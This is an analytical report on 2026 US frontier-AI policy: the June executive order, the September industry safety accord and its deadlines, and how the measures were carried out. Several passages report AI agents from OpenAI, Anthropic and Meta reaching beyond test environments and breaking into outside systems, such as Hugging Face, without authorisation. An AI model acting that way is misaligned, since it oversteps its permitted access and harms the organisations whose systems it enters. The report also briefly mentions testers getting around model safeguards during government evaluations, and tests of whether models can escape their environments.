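The leaked text of the May draft shows that the vetting was voluntary, and *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) had reported this the day before the planned signing. Some reports still describe the draft as compulsory. For example, The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* contrasts the signed order with "the 90-day mandatory testing the earlier draft proposed". The confusion may come from the stricter ideas that officials had discussed earlier in May. Trump rejected a voluntary scheme and then accepted a shorter version of it, so this mistake makes his retreat look much larger than it was.

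A more widespread mistake is to describe the 30 days as the time before a model's public release, as Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), WIRED and O'Brien all do. In the order, they are the days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", as the law firm Pillsbury correctly reads it.

The difference affects how long the public might wait for a model. Suppose a lab gives the government a model on 1 September and the trusted partners receive it on 1 October. The partners might then spend two months repairing their systems before the lab puts the model on sale in December. This three-month wait would comply with the framework because the order sets no limit on how long the partners' early access can last. The May draft counted its 90 days the same way, so the full wait could have been even longer. Axios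 had also heard questions about whether the draft would stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests, and those questions remain open under the signed order.

### Rival readings of the order

The White House presented the order as modest, writing on social media, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models." Others disagreed about how much had changed.

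Cameron, writing in Scientific American, saw a "fundamental shift" from a hands-off approach, and the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) called the order a "notable departure". *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded instead that worries about Mythos had "done very little to change the overall approach", since the leading developers already had testing agreements with the Commerce Department and the new scheme was voluntary too.

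Placing the ideas of that spring on the four-step scale, from a statement (1) to a binding rule (4), shows how far officials considered going and how far they went:

| Measure | Evidence | Step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing like that for medicines | Hassett's public remarks | 4 | Wiles rebuked him |
| Formal review of new models | Unnamed officials | 4, if officials could block a release | Left out of the order |
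| Pentagon tests of models that governments use | Unnamed sources | 3 | Left out of the order |
| May draft | Leaked text | 2 | Unsigned |
| Executive Order 14409 | Published text | 2 | Signed |

CSIS is right about what companies have to do, since the leading labs were on step 2 before Mythos and were still there on 2 June. Cameron's reading fits the politics better, because the NSA and the Treasury now had formal roles in a subject that Trump's advisers had mostly treated as economic competition.

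Cameron describes Biden's approach as voluntary, but Biden's order included a binding duty to report safety tests. Compared with that order, Trump's restored only part of what he had removed. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Trump's order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

Frazier and Rozenshtein focused more on how the White House had handled the order than on how strict it was. On 26 May, when the order still seemed to have been abandoned, they argued that it was about as mild as a federal policy on frontier models could be, and that the White House had no reliable way of settling disagreements about such models. Dropping the order would not keep the government out of AI, they said, because officials would still get access to models through informal channels, on terms they made up for each case. They also warned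 that a White House without a process would overreach in an emergency.

Trump signed the order a week later, but that did not refute Frazier and Rozenshtein. Almost the same text had failed on a Thursday and was signed twelve days later, and the main changes were one number and who had spoken to the president. The June export controls on Anthropic looked very much like the improvised overreach that Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted. Those controls came after the order was in force, so signing it had not given the White House the process it lacked. They also thought that voluntary measures were the most this administration would accept. They were right about rules for the whole industry, but the administration was willing to issue commands to a single company.

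### Without Mythos

Some of this would probably have happened anyway. Trump's 2025 action plan had already recommended model evaluations and a centre much like the clearinghouse. One of Axios's sources said the framework for Pentagon testing was under development before Anthropic announced Mythos.

Another model would also have raised the same problem soon. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in cybersecurity, according to tests by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute that Kahn cites. Yet the administration gave much less attention to how OpenAI shared it. Officials may have been less alarmed by the second such model, or they may have trusted OpenAI more. A dangerous ability may also draw less notice when the developer does not announce that it is withholding the model. If so, GPT-5.5 might have caused a smaller scare than Mythos did, even if Mythos had not come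 first.

The administration would most likely have issued a narrower order later in 2026, mostly about defending government networks, with the National Cyber Director or CISA in the lead. Voluntary testing at the Commerce Department would have continued. The security agencies might not have received early access until another model appeared or an attack occurred.

Bessent's role is the hardest to explain without Mythos. Trump had not named him among the officials chosen to write the 2025 action plan, and his large role in AI policy followed the alarm over what the model could do to banks. Without him, the order would have had one fewer powerful defender after 21 May, and Sacks's phone call might have stopped it for good.

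## From the July 2026 OpenAI incident to the industry accord

During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A further disclosure in September involved government websites. Officials had worried in the spring about what hackers might do with a model like Mythos, but now AI agents had entered outside computers without permission.

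The White House responded with a voluntary agreement, which Trump and six companies signed two to three months after the break-in. In December, the companies accepted deadlines for carrying it out.

| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | |
| Late August | A draft order for an industry self-regulator has stalled | One to two months |
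| 14 September | Trump posts that the danger of AI destroying humanity is a "hoax" | About three weeks |
| 29 September | Trump signs the renaming order and, with six companies, the accord | 15 days |
| 4 October | Trump names Jay Clayton to lead a task force | 5 days |
| 3 December | The task force and the companies agree deadlines | 60 days |
| 31 December | First deadlines | 28 days |
| 31 January 2027 | Remaining deadlines | 31 days |

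### What the incidents changed

The break-in did not change Trump's public view of regulation. His "hoax" post came at least six weeks later, and he still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" only days before he met the companies.

The incidents had a clearer effect on what the companies promised. In the accord, they agreed to make sure that their models do not hack or get into technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects this wording with disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments. Trump's June order dealt mainly with people who might use AI to attack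 computers, so the accord covered a danger the order had largely left out.

The White House had moved faster in the spring. Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell summoned the heads of large banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, and Trump signed an order eight weeks later. It may have done so because Mythos threatened the banks, which the Treasury already had a duty to protect, while no department had a similar interest in Hugging Face. Officials could also treat the break-in as one company's mistake and leave the industry to fix it.

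The incidents explain the promise about hacking, but the timing of the summit, at the end of September, probably had more to do with the congressional elections five weeks later. Several of the executives had also just asked for federal rules, which was another reason to meet. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about the technology. Trump said the executives had also agreed to calm opposition to data centres by giving more money to local schools or helping to reduce energy costs.

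### The self-regulator that stalled

Over the summer, officials had considered a more ambitious draft executive order that would have created a self-regulatory organization for AI. Such an organization is run by the industry and makes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision.

The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit corporation that polices American stockbrokers. It works like this:

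1. Congress makes membership compulsory. With few exceptions, a firm that trades securities for the public has to join.
2. FINRA writes rules for its members. The SEC, the stock-market regulator, has to approve most of them.
3. FINRA's examiners inspect firms' records and look for suspicious trades. The members pay for this through fees.
4. A firm that breaks a rule can face a fine, a suspension or expulsion. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation.
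5. The firm can appeal to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

Such a body for AI could pay engineers more than the government does and change its rules without waiting for Congress. But it could also serve its largest members, who might write rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. FINRA tries to limit this danger by having more public members than industry members on its board.

But FINRA's power comes from the first step on the list, which a president cannot take by order. A broker whom FINRA expels has to stop dealing with the public, whereas a lab could leave an AI self-regulator and keep releasing models. Trump could have required companies that sell AI to the government to join, but Anthropic had already shown that a lab may give up federal work rather than accept terms it dislikes.

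Another legal difficulty was that courts let private bodies help regulate an industry only if a government agency keeps the final say. In November 2024, the D.C. Circuit ruled that even FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC reviewed the decision. An AI self-regulator would need an agency like the SEC above it, with the expertise and legal power to overrule it. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, has some of that expertise but no power to overrule such a body. Labs that agreed through a self-regulator to delay their models might also face antitrust suits unless Congress exempted them.

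The draft had stalled by late August. In theory it was a compromise between the factions in the White House, since it would have given the industry a rule-maker without creating a large new government agency. But David Sacks opposed any new regulator, while Anthropic, some Democrats and safety groups feared letting the industry regulate itself. A body strong enough to satisfy the safety groups would have looked to Sacks like the licensing system he had warned about in May.

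### The summit of 29 September

Trump began the day by introducing America.gov, an AI chatbot that helps people use government services, and promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. He and House Speaker Mike Johnson then met the executives at the White House. According to a seating chart that Trump posted, Jensen Huang of Nvidia sat on his right at lunch and Elon Musk on his left.

The day before the summit, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. On the day of the summit, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord the same day.

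Trump also signed an executive order directing federal agencies on what to call the technology. The order is easy to confuse with the accord, a set of safety promises by companies, because he published the accord under the title "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence".

### The renaming order

Executive Order 14434 directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in official communications and non-statutory documents, according to *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026). *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists websites, reports and policy documents among the materials covered.

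Trump left the definition for later. He gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose one for federal law. He also asked Congress to write the new term into statute.

Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions have not changed. A president cannot amend a law by order, so the main federal definition is still the one Congress passed in 2020. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so it includes both spam filters and frontier models. Dickey expected trouble for people who run AI compliance programmes, because agency documents now use one word and the law uses another.

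AI developers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, used it in this sense when he recently warned that superintelligence was coming soon and that leaders should not hand society over to it. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that in the accord's title the word just means AI. The government's new usage therefore includes the systems that agencies already use to answer questions about passports.

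Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Trump has called people who do not use his term "the enemy". On 4 December he praised the term again, but said the technology "might be too super" at times and called for a little care.

No AI company has to do anything because of the order, so it belongs on step 1 of the four-step scale.

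### What the companies promised

The accord is one page of text and a page of signatures. It is formally headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces most of the text. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman, Huang and Musk. Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, so the White House counts SpaceX as the sixth company.

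Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, as well as the promise about hacking.
2. **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
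3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. **An independent committee of the board.** The committee receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards as models improve. They accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" one day, and said they would take the steps whether or not a law required them.

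Trump compared the document to a constitution and called it "morally binding". Sacks wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters that the document was only "a start" and that ways to deal with the risks were "still under discussion".

The design resembles the way large companies control their finances, where managers keep the records, internal staff check them, an outside firm audits them and a committee of directors receives the results. The structure is sensible, but Enron had all of those things before it collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from Enron for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for other work, so it had good reason to avoid losing Enron as a client. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which limited the other work auditors could do for companies they audit and created a board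 to inspect auditors.

The accord has neither safeguard. A lab can choose and pay its own auditor, and nobody inspects the auditor's work. Financial auditors also have long-established standards to apply, but nobody has settled what counts as an adequate safety control for a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July, would have the government license the auditors, which would solve part of the problem.

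Another gap is that the accord and the Commerce Department's testing agreements do not cover all the same companies. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, though Microsoft has a testing agreement. Meta and Nvidia signed but were not among the five companies with testing agreements in the spring. Only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were in both groups, so officials could not assume that a company that let them test its models had also promised to hire an auditor.

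### Clayton's task force

At the summit, Trump said a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would choose its leader after consulting the industry. He named Clayton five days later.

Trump appointed Clayton after the companies had signed the accord, so the appointment cannot explain its design. Clayton did have a background in securities regulation. Before he moved into intelligence, he chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and supervised FINRA for more than three years in that role. The accord's reliance on audits and board committees would also be familiar to securities lawyers.

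Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson are vice chairs of the task force, Stan reports. Michael works for the Pentagon, which excluded Anthropic from its supply chain. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders finance campaigns against strict AI rules. Vance and Bessent are also members. The group's 120-day term ends on 1 February 2027 if it began on the day Trump named Clayton.

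Another incident led to an instruction in October to report rogue behaviour by AI models. Officials need these reports because a model usually misbehaves first inside its developer's systems, where nobody else can see it. But since Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty, no federal law has required developers of frontier models to report such behaviour. Unless the administration finds a new legal basis, a company that doesn't report it will break no federal reporting rule, although it may break California's.

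### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates. The task force met the six companies and agreed some on 3 December, 65 days after the signing. Semafor broke the news that day, citing an administration official, and the White House published the commitments on X in the evening. Stan sets them out:

| Deadline | Commitment | Layer of the accord |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 2 |
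| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | 3 |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 1 |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 1 |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check compliance | 4 |

The dates make the promises more specific, and outsiders will be able to see whether a company has announced a roadmap or named an auditor. They will find it much harder to tell whether the minimum standards are any good, since each company sets its own. The promise about the board committee is the weakest, because the companies only "aim" to hold the meeting.

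The order of the deadlines is also odd. Each company has to hire an auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so at first the auditor may have little to measure the company against. The practical argument for this order is that an experienced auditor could help a company avoid standards that nobody can check. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later have to judge its own advice.

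The final deadline falls one day before the task force's term ends, counting the term from 4 October. If a board committee reports serious failures on 31 January, Clayton's group will have almost no time to respond unless Trump extends the term.

### The argument over self-policing

The administration's first argument is that fixed rules on AI go out of date quickly. Biden's computing threshold is an example, because developers have since learned to build more capable models with the same computing power. A company and its auditor can change their tests as soon as a new danger appears, while an agency may need more than a year to amend a rule. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, and that companies need that freedom to improve safety as well as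 performance.

This is a good argument against writing detailed technical tests into law but a poor one against penalties, because Congress can require a result and leave the method open. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies design their own financial controls, but an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison.

Kupor and other officials also argue that securities law gives audits legal weight, but the risk of a fraud case depends largely on what a lab tells investors. Suppose that on 31 January one lab admits that it has hired no auditor. A second has hired one, learned of serious failures and said nothing. A third has learned of similar failures but tells investors it passed. The third lab is in serious legal trouble, and the second may be if its silence made its other statements misleading. The first lab has the least to fear from securities law, even though it has broken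 the accord most completely. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to commission a narrow audit and say little about it.

Warnings to investors further weaken the threat of lawsuits. Basu notes that Anthropic's prospectus for a stock-market listing warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that has publicly disclosed this danger will be harder to sue for hiding it, although it could still be liable for a false statement about a particular audit.

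Critics object mainly that the accord has no penalties. Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wanted legal liability, regulation, and a change to the competition that leads companies to make unsafe decisions. His point about competition is the more serious one, because a lab might sincerely support the accord and still cut an evaluation short if a rival is about to release a better model.

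Nuclear power offers some evidence for both sides. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their own plants. In the 1980s the institute repeatedly criticised Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, but the owner did little. In March 1987 the government's nuclear regulator shut the plant down after finding that operators had slept on duty. In January 1988 the institute sent a scathing assessment to the owner's leadership, and the company's two top executives left within months.

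Supporters of the accord can cite the case as proof that a blunt report to the right people can force out a chief executive, although the institute's earlier criticism had failed and the plant's owner made changes only after a regulator closed the plant. The institute also shared its members' strongest motive, which was to prevent another accident anywhere that could turn the public against every nuclear plant in the country. AI labs have less reason to protect one another's reputations, since a scandal at one may send its customers to the others.

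The administration has some leverage, because a lab that ignored the December deadlines might worry about getting the next export-control letter. But courts might not uphold the power to send such letters, which has no formal connection to the accord, and officials would find it hard to justify using a national security law against a company just for hiring its auditor late.

The accord and its deadlines are voluntary, so they are on step 2 of the scale. The October reporting instruction also belongs there unless officials can enforce it. The administration could move the audits to step 3 by refusing to buy AI from unaudited companies. Step 4 would require Congress to pass the kind of law that the six companies acknowledged might one day make sense.

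## Whether a change of position is carried out

Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, gave federal agencies nine tasks that he could not do himself. After a president signs an order, officials in several departments have to find money and staff for it while doing the rest of their jobs. Reporters cover the signing, but few check months later what the officials did.

### How a signed order fails

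Many orders fail for lack of money, which only Congress can provide. Trump's June order, as printed in the Federal Register, was "subject to the availability of appropriations", a standard phrase. Agencies had to pay for the new work out of existing budgets. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, but its 2027 budget request did not specifically ask for money for one, according to the Congressional Research Service.

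The officials responsible for carrying out an order can also leave. The order gave the National Cyber Director a role in five of the nine tasks. Sean Cairncross, who held that post when Trump signed the order, left in November, a month after his head of policy did.

Work can also stall when several agencies share it. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share the job of designing the framework for early access to frontier models. The Congressional Research Service lists the Treasury as the lead, but the order does not put any of the three in charge of the others.

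If an agency misses a deadline, outsiders can do little about it, because the order, like most modern executive orders, ends with a clause that denies anyone the right to enforce it in court. The president can pressure the head of the agency, but someone has to notice the delay first, which is harder when the results are secret.

An order can also be carried out and then revoked. In July 2024 Biden's White House reported that agencies had met every deadline in the first nine months of his AI order. Trump revoked the order six months later, but some of the work survived because the Commerce Department kept its AI testing unit and the unit's agreements with companies. A new president may find it easier to cancel an instruction than to give up a useful team.

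### Three earlier measures

Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University measured how often federal agencies had carried out earlier AI policies. Their paper, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (Stanford HAI, 2022), covers two orders from Trump's first term, on American leadership in AI and on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They looked for public evidence that agencies had met each requirement, and searched more than 200 agencies for two kinds of document that the orders called for.

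Less than 40% of the requirements on agencies could be verified as met. Of the agencies examined for plans identifying their powers to regulate AI, 88% had not provided one. Roughly half had not filed an inventory of their own uses of AI.

Some agencies may have done the work without publishing it, so the true completion rate could be higher. But the change of president does not explain the gaps, because Biden left both of Trump's orders in force. Deadlines set by statute could be missed too. The 2020 act required the White House budget office to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI by September 2021, but the office did not issue it until March 2024.

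The study describes the government of 2022, and some of its findings are now out of date. Congress wrote the inventories into law in December 2022, and two years later agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in them.

### What companies did after promising

Companies have a mixed record too. In 2023 Biden's White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised to:

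- test their models for dangerous abilities, using both their own staff and outsiders;
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
- protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that a thief would need to copy them;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people identify AI-generated sound and images;
- publish what their models can and cannot do;
- research the risks to society;
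- use AI on problems such as disease and climate change.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests. They gave a company a point only if its own public documents showed that it had met the test by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-test pairs. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

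The average company met 53% of the tests.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

(The paper prints 37% for Adobe, but its group averages work out only if Adobe scored 50%.)

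Results varied even more by commitment. These are the averages for four of them; the one for information sharing is calculated from its four separate tests:

| Commitment | Average | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated content | 92% | 14 companies got full marks |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information with the government |
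| Rewarding reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The highest average is misleading because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and so passed some of the tests without doing anything. The other half still averaged 84%. For the security of model weights, the paper gives 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure is impossible because eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none passed more than two of the three tests, so the average could not be above 21%.

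All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models, but none showed that it had supported efforts to help the public understand AI.

A company could keep its commitments and still get a low score. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures private. The commitments also covered only models more powerful than those already available, so a company that never built one could say that they required very little of it. But the scoring was sometimes generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

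The scores also don't measure how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, because a company that would have tested its models anyway gets the same score as one that started testing because of the White House. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better.

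The results are still relevant to the September 2026 accord because five of its six signatories, all but Elon Musk's xAI, had also signed in 2023. Those five averaged 71%, so they can be expected to do a good part of what they promise. But the companies did worst on security, which outsiders cannot see, and much of the accord concerns internal controls that are just as hard to see. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by requiring an outside auditor, and since December it has had deadlines. Wang and colleagues wanted companies to go further and report publicly on each promise, perhaps after six months.

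### What agencies did about the June order

Four of the nine tasks in Executive Order 14409 matter most. The due dates come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Task | Lead | Due | Known progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security directives for civilian agencies | CISA | 2 July 2026 | CISA issued one on 10 June |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | 2 July 2026 | White House announced it on 14 July |
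| Classified tests of models' cyber abilities | NSA | 1 August 2026 | Work was continuing on 29 July |
| Voluntary framework for early access | Treasury | 1 August 2026 | Work was continuing on 29 July |

CISA easily met its deadline for the security directive. Agencies must now repair software flaws on timelines that depend on how risky each flaw is (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). CISA said the directive reflected the priorities in Trump's order, according to CyberScoop. But it came out only eight days after Trump signed the order, so CISA had probably begun writing it beforehand.

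The directive does not bind private companies, including federal contractors, although agencies have to review their contracts with companies that run government systems (*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), from the law firm Wiley). It also does little to get better security tools to hospitals and utilities, which is another part of CISA's task.

Agencies do not always follow binding instructions. Starks (2026), in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*, reports that government auditors found agencies had not taken required steps to protect operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

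The White House (2026) named the clearinghouse Gold Eagle and said it would use "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government". The announcement came 12 days late, a minor delay for a new programme.

Anyone who finds a flaw can report it through VINCE, an online platform that the government runs with Carnegie Mellon University. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Gold Eagle would focus on open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers and have been overwhelmed by AI-generated bug reports. The government also wants to keep researchers from duplicating each other's scans.

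Less of Gold Eagle was new than its launch suggested. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that officials had worked with the university on a new platform, but GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* describes a tool inside a platform CISA already had. Executive Gov reports that CISA's older programme for disclosing flaws continues alongside it. Technology companies had also set up two similar programmes, Akrites and Athena.

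It was unclear at first who would run Gold Eagle day to day. CyberScoop and The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* placed it in the Treasury. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) said the administration had not specified which agency would oversee daily operations. Both accounts may be right, since a department can be responsible for a programme that another agency's staff run.

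Gold Eagle can't order companies to fix anything, and it depends on them to report what they find voluntarily. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies might hesitate to tell the government about a flaw that has no fix yet, because they don't know how the law would protect them. The main protection came from a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. When Gold Eagle began, Congress had extended that law only to 30 September 2026, as K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned.

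The White House said in July that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking reports. That shows the programme was operating, but a better measure of its value would be how many serious flaws people repaired sooner because of it. Experts in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first.

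On 29 July, three days before the frontier-model tasks (the classified tests and the voluntary framework) were due, K&L Gates wrote that work on them was continuing separately from Gold Eagle. The NSA could finish the tests without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement would not prove that it had missed the deadline.

Several of the other tasks are almost impossible to fail. Trump told the Pentagon and the committee that oversees national security systems to "prioritize" their cyber defence, and told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting AI-assisted hackers. The budget office had to determine whether any grant programmes had money for research on finding flaws, and a finding that none did would complete the task.

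Responsibility shifted again in the autumn, when Trump set up Jay Clayton's task force. The task force did not include CISA, although the agency leads one of the nine tasks and has a part in four others. In *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026), experts say that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure.

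### Testing at CAISI

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, does most of the known testing of American frontier models, under agreements that do not depend on the June order. The newest agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, date from 5 May 2026, according to Axios.

Some of the best public descriptions of a test date from late 2024, when the unit and its British counterpart examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The work went roughly like this:

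1. The developer gave the testers access to the unreleased model.
2. The testers set it tasks in biology, hacking and software development, and compared the results with those of older models. For example, o1 solved 45% of a set of 40 hacking exercises, while the best older model solved 35%.
3. In Claude's case they also tried to get around the safeguards, and routinely succeeded.
4. They gave their findings to the developer, which decided what to do about them.

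Such tests can make a product safer. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws that an attacker could have used to take over a session of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It had good reason to, since the repair was quick and customers would not have wanted a product with those flaws. The case does not show what a company would do if CAISI's findings meant delaying an important model by six months.

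The public learns about only some of this work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI does not need an agreement to test a model that anyone can download, and in September 2025 it published a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

A signed agreement is not evidence that a test has taken place. In October 2026, Curi's anonymous sources mentioned reviews of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but not of models from Microsoft or xAI, which had signed agreements five months earlier. Microsoft and xAI may have had no new model that needed a review.

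CAISI's budget of $15 million a year is small for the work of testing models from five large American developers, studying Chinese models and writing standards. If each employee cost $300,000 a year, including overheads, the budget would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing.

In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the administration asking it to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reports that they also wanted agencies to test more rigorously whether models can escape the closed environments where developers try them out. Senators can support testing even without a new law on it, because Congress sets CAISI's budget.

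### Six questions for any announcement

A reader can judge a new AI policy fairly quickly by asking six questions. The table applies them to the framework for early access to frontier models, using the text of the June order.

| Question | A strong answer | The early-access framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | One named official | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA together |
| By what date? | A deadline for a result that people can check | 1 August 2026 for the design, but no date for a first review |
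| Under what authority? | A statute that clearly covers the task | The president's authority over agencies, with none over developers |
| With what money? | Funds that Congress has set aside for it | Existing budgets |
| What happens on refusal? | A penalty that courts would uphold | Nothing |
| Who can verify it? | The public, or an independent auditor with full access | Officials with security clearance and, in part, the developers |

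The framework does poorly on all six, but it could still work. The leading labs were already letting CAISI test their models, and they want good relations with the government. The order itself contains no penalty, but the labs may also fear an export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

The answers can also change after the announcement, for example if Congress provides money or a department makes participation a condition of its contracts. The questions are therefore worth asking again on the day a task is due and a few months later.

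The last question is the hardest to answer for this framework, because the tests that decide which models it covers are classified. Democrats will run the congressional committees from January and can ask for classified briefings. For everyone else, the most convincing evidence would be a developer announcing that it had delayed or changed a model because of what the government found.
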